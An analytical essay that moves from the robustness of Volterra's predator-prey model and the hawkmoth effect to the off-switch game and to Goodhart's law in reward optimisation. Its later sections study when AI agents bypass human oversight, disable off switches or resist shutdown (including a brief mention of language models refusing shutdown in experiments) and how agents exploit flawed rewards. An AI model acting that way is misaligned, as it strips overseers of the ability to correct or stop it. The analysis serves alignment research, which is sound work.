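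Mathematicians call a system structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) trace the idea to Andronov and Pontrjagin, who defined it in 1937 for systems with two variables. In a structurally stable system, for any tolerance, however strict, if the change to the equations is small enough, a continuous, reversible deformation can turn the old trajectories into the new ones without moving any point by more than the tolerance. No such deformation can turn a closed loop into a spiral, so Volterra's model isn't structurally stable. According to Räz, this is the main mathematical reason many population biologists do not consider the model a realistic account of predators and prey.

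### The prediction that survives crowding

Volterra wanted to explain the Adriatic catch, and for that the averages matter more than the cycles. Dividing the predator equation by y shows that ln y changes at the rate bx − m. Over a complete cycle ln y returns to its starting value, so the average of x must be m/b. By the same argument, the average of y is r/a.

If people catch both species at the same rate q, removing the same proportion of each, the prey's growth rate falls to r − q and the predators' death rate rises to m + q. The average number of prey becomes (m + q)/b, which is higher than before, and the average number of predators becomes (r − q)/a, which is lower. Killing predators and prey at the same rate therefore raises the prey's share, a result known as the Volterra principle. When people fish less, as they did during the war, the predators' share rises.

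With crowding, the populations settle at the equilibrium, so its values replace the averages. The prey again rise to (m + q)/b. The predators fall to (r − q − ε(m + q)/b)/a. The principle therefore holds for every value of ε that lets both species survive. In the numerical example, with q = 0.1 per year, the results are:

| | No crowding | Slight crowding (ε = 0.0001) | Heavy crowding (ε = 0.005) |
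|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run behaviour | endless cycles | steady numbers | steady numbers |
| Without fishing | 100 prey, 50 predators | 100 prey, 49.5 predators | 100 prey, 25 predators |
| With fishing | 120 prey, 45 predators | 120 prey, 44.4 predators | 120 prey, 15 predators |

Even heavy crowding, which halves the number of predators, does not reverse the effect of fishing, because the predator equation alone fixes the prey's equilibrium and ε does not appear in it. Leaving out crowding therefore makes the model's prediction about cycles wrong but does not change its prediction about fishing, and someone who rejected the model because of its cycles would have lost a good result. Whether the principle explains the Adriatic catch is less certain. Räz notes that Pearson disputed the statistics as early as 1927, and treats Volterra's account as showing how the shift could have happened.

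### Robustness analysis and its critics

Volterra left out more than crowding. For example, well-fed predators catch fewer prey than his equations imply, and animals come in whole numbers. Nobody can include every such factor and still solve the equations. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins recommended trying to derive the same result from several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, a method called robustness analysis. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If all the models give the result, it is less likely to be a by-product of any one simplification.

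Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, use Volterra's result as their main example. They distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it survives changes to the numbers in a model, such as r and m. It has structural robustness if it survives changes to the causes that the model includes, such as adding crowding. And it has representational robustness if it survives a move to a different kind of mathematics. To check this last kind, they simulated individual animals moving and eating partly at random, with no differential equations at all. They conclude that the Volterra principle is robust in all of these ways. (Structural robustness is a property of one result, while structural stability concerns a system's whole pattern of behaviour, which is why the principle can have the former although Volterra's model lacks the latter.)

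The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among false models is not evidence that their shared result is true. If we knew that one of the models was true, but not which, any result they all shared would have to be true. But we usually know that all of them are false. Their agreement may then come from a false assumption they share, and adding more models with the same assumption would not help.

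Levins replied the same year that he had never meant robustness analysis to replace observation, only to find out how far a result extends. Weisberg thinks it also gives "low-level confirmation" that a mathematical structure can adequately represent a real phenomenon, though not that the phenomenon will occur. Räz also describes Schupbach's proposal that each new model rules out a rival explanation of the result. Before anyone added crowding, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the principle held only because Volterra's prey could multiply without limit. The calculation with crowding removes that suspicion. Schupbach's view seems the most useful, because it indicates which model to build next. It also implies that robustness analysis is limited, since a model can't remove a suspicion about an assumption it still makes.

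Räz's own result partly supports Orzack and Sober. Weisberg had derived the principle from Volterra's model, from one with crowding, and from one that also had satiation, meaning that each predator's catch levels off as prey become plentiful. Räz shows that all three are special cases of

dx/dt = r x f(x) − p(x)y
dy/dt = p(x)y − my

where f describes how the prey's growth per head depends on their numbers, and p how much each predator eats. He then proves that the principle holds at the equilibrium whenever f never rises with x and p always does. So the three models did not provide independent support. They agreed because they had these two properties in common.

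But a biologist can also use the theorem to decide what to look for in a real population. Growth per head may rise with numbers when prey are scarce, and a predator may catch less as prey become more numerous if the prey are toxic or get in its way. Either can make the principle fail, so Räz concludes that Weisberg and Reisman stated it too broadly. He also thinks it can fail at a stable equilibrium, but his own stability condition seems to rule this out for small increases in killing. The prey's share can fall only if their growth per head rises proportionally faster with x than the predators' catch does, and the equilibrium is stable only if that growth rises more slowly.

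There is a further gap in the case of satiation, because that model can settle into permanent cycles of a fixed size. A theorem about the equilibrium then doesn't establish anything about the average catch without a proof that the two change together. Volterra proved this for his own equations, but Räz finds no such proof for this model.

### Small errors in the equations of a fish pond

Crowding takes centuries to ruin Volterra's cycles in the numerical example. In other systems a small error in the equations does its damage much sooner. Frigg and colleagues claim that even the slightest error in a nonlinear model's equations can make its probability forecasts useless for decisions. Their main example is an imaginary pond where the fish population changes every week. A forecaster believes that if the population is a fraction ρ of the most the pond can hold, next week's fraction will be

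4ρ(1 − ρ)

This is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The true rule is a mixture, nine parts of this formula to one part of

(16/5)ρ(1 − 2ρ² + ρ³)

In any one week, the forecaster's rule is wrong by at most 0.005.

Nobody can measure the starting population exactly, so Frigg and colleagues apply both rules to 1,024 values close to the true one, which gives two probability forecasts. The forecasts still overlap fairly well after four weeks, but by eight weeks they do not overlap at all, and the forecaster is confident of things that won't happen. To check that this was not bad luck, the researchers repeated the test from 2,048 starting points. At eight weeks the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the original example.

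They also imagine a casino that takes bets on the pond, with odds based on the forecaster's four-week probabilities, which look nearly right. Each of nine gamblers bets a tenth of their wealth on every outcome whose stated probability falls in a certain range, such as between 1/16 and 1/8. The gamblers know nothing about fish, yet most casinos that start with a million pounds go bust within a few rounds, and none lasts beyond about 40.

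In ordinary chaos, small errors in the starting point grow quickly, but someone with the right equations can allow for this by giving a range of outcomes with reliable probabilities. This doesn't work when the equations are wrong, because the probabilities are wrong too. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. They want to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction has to argue that it is structurally stable. They point out that structurally stable systems are typical in two dimensions, where Volterra's model is an exception, but not in general, as Smale showed in 1966. They concede that the step from structural instability to diverging forecasts is only plausible, because they know of no rigorous proof.

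Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that small errors in a model's equations sometimes ruin its forecasts faster than ordinary chaos would, but deny that this is the general rule. They argue that a model can lack structural stability without making large errors, and that the logistic map is not typical of the models scientists use. Determining whether a particular model has the problem requires evidence about that model. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail, and maintain that a structurally unstable model with an error in its equations faces limits in principle. Part of the disagreement may be about terms. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that writers sometimes use "hawkmoth effect" rather loosely.

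Volterra's predator-prey equations support Nabergall and colleagues on the main point. The equations are structurally unstable, but they remain accurate for decades when the crowding they leave out is slight. The definition of structural stability does not include how fast an error grows, so a forecaster cannot tell from a model's structural instability when to stop trusting it.

She can work this out from the growth rate. In the logistic map errors double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.04 by the fourth and 0.64 by the eighth, when it covers most of the possible range. This is roughly when the pond forecasts diverged. But Frigg and colleagues are right that a small error in a single step is not reassuring by itself. The forecaster could compare her rule with the true one week by week, find them almost identical, and still ruin her casino.

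The error also spoils different forecasts in the pond than in Volterra's model. Leaving crowding out of Volterra's model gives good short-run predictions but wrong long-run ones. In the pond, the two probability forecasts become similar again by the sixteenth and thirty-second weeks, when both have spread out into the population's long-run pattern. The forecaster can therefore predict fairly well how often the population will be high or low over many years, even though she can't predict its size in week eight. Frigg and colleagues warn that forecasts for other systems may not recover in this way.

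### Questions to ask about an omitted factor

Whether an omission matters depends on which prediction the model is used for and how accurate that prediction has to be. Volterra's predator-prey model without crowding can predict next year's populations well and get the effect of fishing right, but still be wrong about the next thousand years.

They can then ask how large the omitted factor is relative to what the model keeps. The comparison needs a ratio without units, because the size of a coefficient depends on the units chosen. In the numerical example, ε was 0.0001, but it would be 0.1 for the same crowding if biologists counted the prey in thousands. The ratio εx*/r, the fraction of the prey's growth that crowding removes at equilibrium, is 1% in both cases.

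A small ratio justifies leaving an effect out only if the effect does not accumulate. Errors in the same direction build up much faster than errors that partly cancel. If a quantity is 1% too high at each step and the errors multiply, after a hundred steps it is about 2.7 times the correct value. If each error is equally likely to be 1% up or down, independently of the others, the result is typically off by about 10%.

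An omitted factor can also matter because it would break an exact balance or symmetry that the result depends on. Volterra's cycles last forever only because the trace is exactly zero, and almost any addition to the equations would make it positive or negative. The effect of fishing does not depend on such a coincidence. One way to spot a fragile result is to change each assumption slightly and see whether the result changes only slightly or disappears.

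Finally, one omission may offset another. Satiation alone makes small cycles grow, because each predator takes a smaller fraction of the prey when prey are plentiful, while crowding alone makes them shrink. Suppose that each predator's catch is proportional to 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number of prey in suitable units, and that predators die at half the rate at which fully fed ones multiply. Räz's stability condition then implies that the two effects cancel when the prey's equilibrium is about 23% of the number at which they would level off without predators. In such a population, small cycles would neither shrink nor grow to a first approximation, much as Volterra's model predicts even though it omits both factors. Adding only crowding would make the model more realistic, but it would then wrongly predict that the cycles shrink.

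## The off-switch game: an AI that defers to a human who never errs

An AI agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off, and tried to write a utility function that would make an agent behave this way. At best, their agent was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a very simple model to show that an agent that is unsure what people want can have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

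### The game and its theorem

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one action the robot might take. The action is worth U to the human, where U can be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so both players receive the same payoff.

The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to intervene, for instance by disabling the switch, which yields a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

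A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Averaged over the robot's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

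Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. The difference of 3 comes from the 30% of cases in which the human prevents a loss of 10.

The result requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, waiting would on average be worth only some fraction of E[U], so the robot would do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off. But when a human presses the switch, the robot gets evidence that the action was bad by the robot's own standard. The model isolates how uncertainty about human preferences gives the robot a reason to defer, even though nobody has programmed it to obey.

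If the robot is certain of U, it no longer has a reason to defer to the human. When U is certainly +10, waiting and acting are both worth exactly 10. This is an exact balance, like the one that sustained Volterra's cycles, and almost anything the model leaves out will break it.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now let U be +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and let the human decide wrongly with probability q. Waiting earns 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake:

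10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10(p − q)

Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1). If p is above one half, acting is better than switching off, and the robot waits only if q is at most 1 − p, the probability it gives to the action being harmful.

| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of waiting if q = 5% | Largest human error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 6.5 | 30% |
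| 0.90 | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

A human who errs 5% of the time is good enough for the first two robots but not for the last. The claim that her errors have a negligible effect, in Musgrave's sense, therefore can't be tested by studying her alone. The claim can also become false without any change in her, because the robot's doubt shrinks as it learns. A robot that has learned everything it can may have no doubt left, and then no reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference.

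The robot also tolerates more human error when the bad outcome is worse. If that outcome is −100 instead of −10, a robot with p = 0.99 tolerates an error rate of about 9%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the value of waiting that covers any belief about U and allows different error rates for good and bad actions. The formula implies that a robot that would otherwise act should wait if the harm it expects the human to prevent is at least as large as the benefit it expects her to block by mistake.

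Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put human error back in the same paper that introduced the game. They assumed that people err less when more is at stake, so that the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. The robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later found the exact condition for waiting:

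|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β = 5, for example, the human lets through 27% of actions worth −5 but only about 2% of those worth −20. A robot that expects an action to be worth +5 waits for her if σ is at least about 7. If it learns enough to bring σ below that, it acts without waiting.

It is sometimes fine for a robot to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch. In the last row of the table, the human also does better if the robot doesn't ask her, as long as its 99% confidence is justified. If such actions are good only half the time, the robot still acts, and her true average payoff is 0 instead of the 4.5 she would have got if it had asked.

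A designer can't solve this just by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the human gains most from the game when the robot's uncertainty matches its evidence. A robot that is more uncertain than that defers more but achieves less, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework to which the off-switch game belongs. In this framework, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility, which it has to infer from what the person does.

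In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth 2 or −50. The human knows θ and can advise the robot, which doesn't know it. But in 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then believes the risky option is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human says.

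In 5% of games, the sign error occurs and θ = 1. These games contribute −2.5 to the human's average payoff over all games, and she can never gain more than 2 in any other game, so no strategy gives her a positive average payoff. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down is worse than carrying on. The robot is quite uncertain about θ, but it is certain about the sign, which it gets wrong.

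Carey then tried a robot programmed to obey the shutdown command no matter what it calculates. The human can now ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it does something else, which gives her 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works, she loses again. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it would lose by shutting down is also fragile, because its behaviour then depends on whether avoiding the switch is slightly worse or slightly better for it.

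Carey concludes that designers should look for a guarantee that requires only one small, verified part of the program to be correct, rather than the whole prior and reward function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats the shutdown command as a kind of emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on the task. But in the original game, the robot values the command only for what it reveals about U.

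The robot can also have the wrong model of the human. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Gleave describes an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes. In the numerical example, such a robot would greatly overestimate q.

A robot with a correct model of a perfectly rational human may still be unsure what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases where every action that is best for her real goal is also best for another goal. Suppose her real goal has one best action, the other goal has four including that one, and she picks among equally good actions with equal probability. If the robot starts out considering the two goals equally likely and sees her take the shared action, it should be only 80% sure of the real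 one.

### What each player can see

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private information but keeps the human perfectly rational and the two players' payoffs identical.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

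| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human can infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only best pair of policies, so the assistant sometimes bypasses a human who never makes mistakes.

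It might seem that giving the human more information would restore deference. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer, at no cost to either player, if its observations add nothing to what she already knows. But they also show that a partial improvement can have the opposite effect. In another version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

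| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, which is worth 1. If she sees the full number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running type A code without asking and asking only about type B is worth 4/3. Under that plan, she knows that any code she is asked about is type B, so she can refuse only when the version is 1.0. The extra information makes both players better off, and the assistant defers less.

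Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the assistant less information, and when they let it send the human a few more messages. An assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer, but in some games, allowing one more message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. So a designer can't assume that bringing a system closer to the original game's conditions will make it defer more.

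Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out another omission. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore makes deference depend on where else the robot can get its information, as well as on whether its uncertainty is well calibrated.

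### When asking has a cost

The robot has to wait while a person answers its question. If each question reduces the payoff by c, waiting in the numerical example is worth 10(p − q) − c, so for p above one half the robot asks only if c is at most 10(1 − p − q). With a human who never errs and p = 0.99, the robot stops asking once c exceeds 0.1, although the action is worth up to 10.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for sending messages to a version of the game where the robot learns the human's tastes from her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. They proved that if there is any such penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. When there is no penalty but the human is fallible, the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

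Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom made 30 somewhat noisy choices. Robots that kept a probability distribution over the human's utilities sometimes deferred, while one that kept only a single best estimate never did. The theorem already implied this, so the simulation illustrates the result without adding independent support. They conclude that developers shouldn't build AI systems from models that fail to account for uncertainty. This seems reasonable, but uncertainty is necessary for deference without guaranteeing it, since Carey's faulty robot was uncertain and still didn't defer.

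Freedman and Gleave question whether a robot that doesn't ask is necessarily a problem. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. One that picked up mugs without asking, but stopped whenever someone told it to, could be both useful and safe. The original game can't represent the second robot, because in that game acting without asking and disabling the switch are the same move. Benavoli and colleagues likewise count every failure to defer as disabling the switch. This simplification makes the game easy to analyse, but a result about when robots stop asking may not apply to when they resist shutdown.

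Freedman and Gleave also extend the game to many rounds. Suppose it lasts 100 rounds and the robot can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth +1. It proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that a is bad, but it might find something better in the 99 rounds left. So it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and then proposes b. The human can fix this if she can also reply "wait", because the robot then has no reason to read "shut down" as a mere objection to a.

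In longer games the human has to evaluate longer plans, and Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes. She could approve one small action at a time, but then the burden of repeated requests adds up. They found that their robots usually failed fairly gracefully, by pausing or seeking more information instead of carrying out the action the human had rejected, but Carey's robot did what she had told it not to do and lost 50. The robots that failed gracefully had correct beliefs about their own uncertainty, unlike Carey's.

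### Several robots at once

A human may also have to supervise more than one robot. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extended the game to several agents. Agrawal and colleagues later asked whether robots that would each defer when alone still defer in a group.

In their example, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the result is a weighted average of what each would have earned alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager's β is 1, so an agent on its own waits if the expected value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Each would therefore wait if the other were switched off.

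When both agents are active, each has a new reason not to wait, because the manager might cancel its campaign and run only the other agent's, which it expects to lose money. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without waiting. They then expect payoffs of −0.10 and +0.10, whereas they would expect 0.39 and 0.40 if both waited.

With these numbers, each agent is barely inside the range where it would wait alone, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over if the value of running both campaigns is exactly the sum of their separate values. They regard this as a special case that small changes can break. For instance, if running both adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign no longer waits when the other agent acts.

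### A mechanism or a design

Defenders of the off-switch game reply that it was meant to illustrate a mechanism, not to validate a design. Gleave writes that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and the others who originated the framework never believed it solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions.

The 2016 paper mostly supports this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the game "an abstract model", show that human error can stop the robot from deferring, and leave errors in the robot's model to future work. But they claim more than that a mechanism exists. They say the game stands in for situations with many people and machines, communication and deception, and they expect its qualitative results to generalise. They also conclude that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives "leads to safer designs".

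In later models, where humans make mistakes and asking them has a downside, a robot's uncertainty about what people want still gives it a reason to defer. But the prediction that it will defer is much less robust, because other reasons can outweigh this one. Agrawal and colleagues mention experiments in which language models refused to shut down in order to complete a task, but these don't test the theorem, since the developers hadn't built the models to maximise a person's uncertain utility.

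The claim about safer designs depends on what counts as "appropriate" uncertainty. In Carey's example, the robot would have had to consider the possibility that its own reward function had the wrong sign. Gleave answers that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though he adds that some are more fragile than others. That is a fair point about engineering in general, but it is a weak defence of an off switch, because people need the switch most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

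## Optimising a flawed measure: the shape of the error decides the result

People often can't measure what they want, so they measure something related to it and reward high scores. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

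Goodhart's law matters for AI agents because developers train them on a reward, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for what the developers want. Training favours behaviour that scores well, whatever goals the agent ends up with. In the simplest model of a proxy, optimising it harder keeps helping, although the law, taken literally, implies that this will eventually stop helping or do harm.

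### A proxy with a bell-curve error

Suppose an agent chooses among many options. Each has a true value V, but the agent sees only a score S = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. The agent takes the option with the highest score. Let V and X follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and σ², respectively.

To find how much true value to expect from an option with score s, consider the quantity V − S/(1+σ²). Its covariance with S is 1 − (1+σ²)/(1+σ²), which is zero. For bell curves added together like this, zero covariance means independence, so the quantity averages zero whatever the score is. Therefore

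E[V | S = s] = s/(1+σ²)

With σ = 1, the true value V averages half the score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 4.58 and the winner's true value averages about 2.3. An agent that could see V directly would get 3.24 on average.

The winning option's true value is lower than its score, but it is still far above average, and choosing from more options raises it further. A larger error slows this improvement but doesn't reverse it. With σ = 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a true value of about 1.0.

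### The same error with a heavier tail

Now change only the shape of the error, by giving it the density 2/(π(1+x²)²). Its average is still 0 and its variance is still 1, but very large errors are much more common. An error beyond 5 in either direction turns up about once in 300 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for the bell curve. The average true value of the winning option is then:

| Number of options | Bell-curve error | Heavy-tailed error |
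|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

If value and error both follow bell curves, an option that scores 10 most likely has a value of 5 and an error of 5. With the heavy-tailed error, it is far more likely to have an average value and an error of 10. An error of 10 is about 10,000 times rarer than an error near 0, but a true value of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than an average one, and the option would also need an error of 5. With this heavy-tailed error, a score of 3 still indicates a true value of about 1.5, but a score of 10 indicates only 0.4.

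A developer might not notice the difference in advance. If she checked 50 options by hand, she would have about an 85% chance of seeing no error larger than 5. She could also compare the best of 10 with the best of 100, find that more selection helped, and wrongly conclude that the best of a million would be better still. A small change in σ changes the prediction only slightly, but a change in the tail, where errors are too rare to show up in a small sample, reverses it.

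Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If an agent picks at random among options that score above some threshold, their average true value falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises, provided certain conditions hold. The value and the error must be independent, and the average value must be finite. The error must have a heavy tail, meaning roughly that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. As t grows, the chance of a true value above t must also shrink faster than the chance of an error above t, by a factor that grows faster than t. They also proved a converse. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as the bell curve's does, and true value has no upper limit, average true value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

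*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also traces the outcome to the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The table shows the weak form in the long run, because even the top-scoring option out of a million is no worse than a random choice. But a developer who went from 100 options to a million would still lose nearly all she had gained.

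### Penalising distance from the original policy

Developers of language models know that their rewards are flawed, so they usually penalise a model for moving away from its original policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people prefer. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original. This divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

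Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty is unreliable when scores have a heavy tail. In the heavy-tailed example, the original policy produces a score above 10,000 about twice in ten trillion outputs. A new policy could produce such outputs once in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Those outputs score 15,000 on average, so the average score would rise by 15. The divergence would be only about 0.02 nats, because the policy is unchanged 99.9% of the time. With bell-curve scores of the same variance, no policy could gain more than about 0.3 at that divergence. A higher threshold gives a larger score for a smaller penalty, while the average true value hardly changes.

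The penalty works much better with light tails. If the value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

The heavy-tail result shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and that true value might increase too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence fixed, because the agent could then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme.

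No real reward model has a heavy tail in the strict sense. A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many outputs, so one of them has the highest score. The heavy tail is therefore an idealisation, and the theorem is a good guide in practice only if training can reach large enough scores. To investigate this, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

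They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best string they found would have diverged from the original policy by about 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 in average reward. This is evidence against a dangerous tail in those two models, but they searched only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

A developer could also rule out a heavy tail by capping the reward, but whether that is harmless depends on the task. Financial returns, for example, have heavy tails, so a trading agent with a capped reward would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

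### Errors that depend on the true value

So far the error has been independent of the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not. V follows a standard bell curve. When V is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. The tails are light, and the score is right on average at every level of true value. But an option that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error, because an error of 9 is only 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, while a true value of 10 is ten standard deviations from it. As the score rises, expected true value tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because V is increasingly likely to be near the top of the range in which errors occur. The example still shows that, without independence, a light tail does not guarantee that harder selection keeps helping.

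Dependence between the error and the true value can reverse the usual effect of the error's tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In this case, optimisation drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the result depends on the shape of the error because the proxy leaves out some of what people value. People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. All of the attributes draw on a shared resource, so the world can contain only so much of them. A robot is given a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps increasing that proxy towards its maximum. The robot measures the included attributes perfectly, but it raises the proxy by taking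 resources from the attributes left out.

They proved that true utility falls below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than any given standard. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical conditions. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

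To see what each condition contributes, suppose a video platform's proxy is watch time, w, which leaves out well-being, h. Both start at 5, and their sum can't exceed 10.

- If utility is w + h, the robot can drive h down as far as it likes. Each unit lost from h adds one to w, so utility stays at 10.
- If utility is 10 − 2⁻ʷ − 2⁻ʰ, both attributes have diminishing returns and utility starts at 9.9. When h can't go below 0, utility falls only to 9.0. When h can reach −5 it falls to −22, and when h can reach −10 it falls to about −1,014.

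The shared resource gives the robot a reason to reduce h. Diminishing returns mean people lose more from the fall in h than they gain from the rise in w, and the minimum level of h determines how large the loss can be. The proxy omits well-being in every version, so the omission alone doesn't cause the loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is milder than their theorem. In it, a recommender system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being) whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Utility is the sum of the four, and its maximum is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others. Utility is then about 14.1, or 29% below the maximum.

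They propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes what they currently care about most. This helps as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. The robot must also let people change its objective, which is the problem that the off-switch game addresses.

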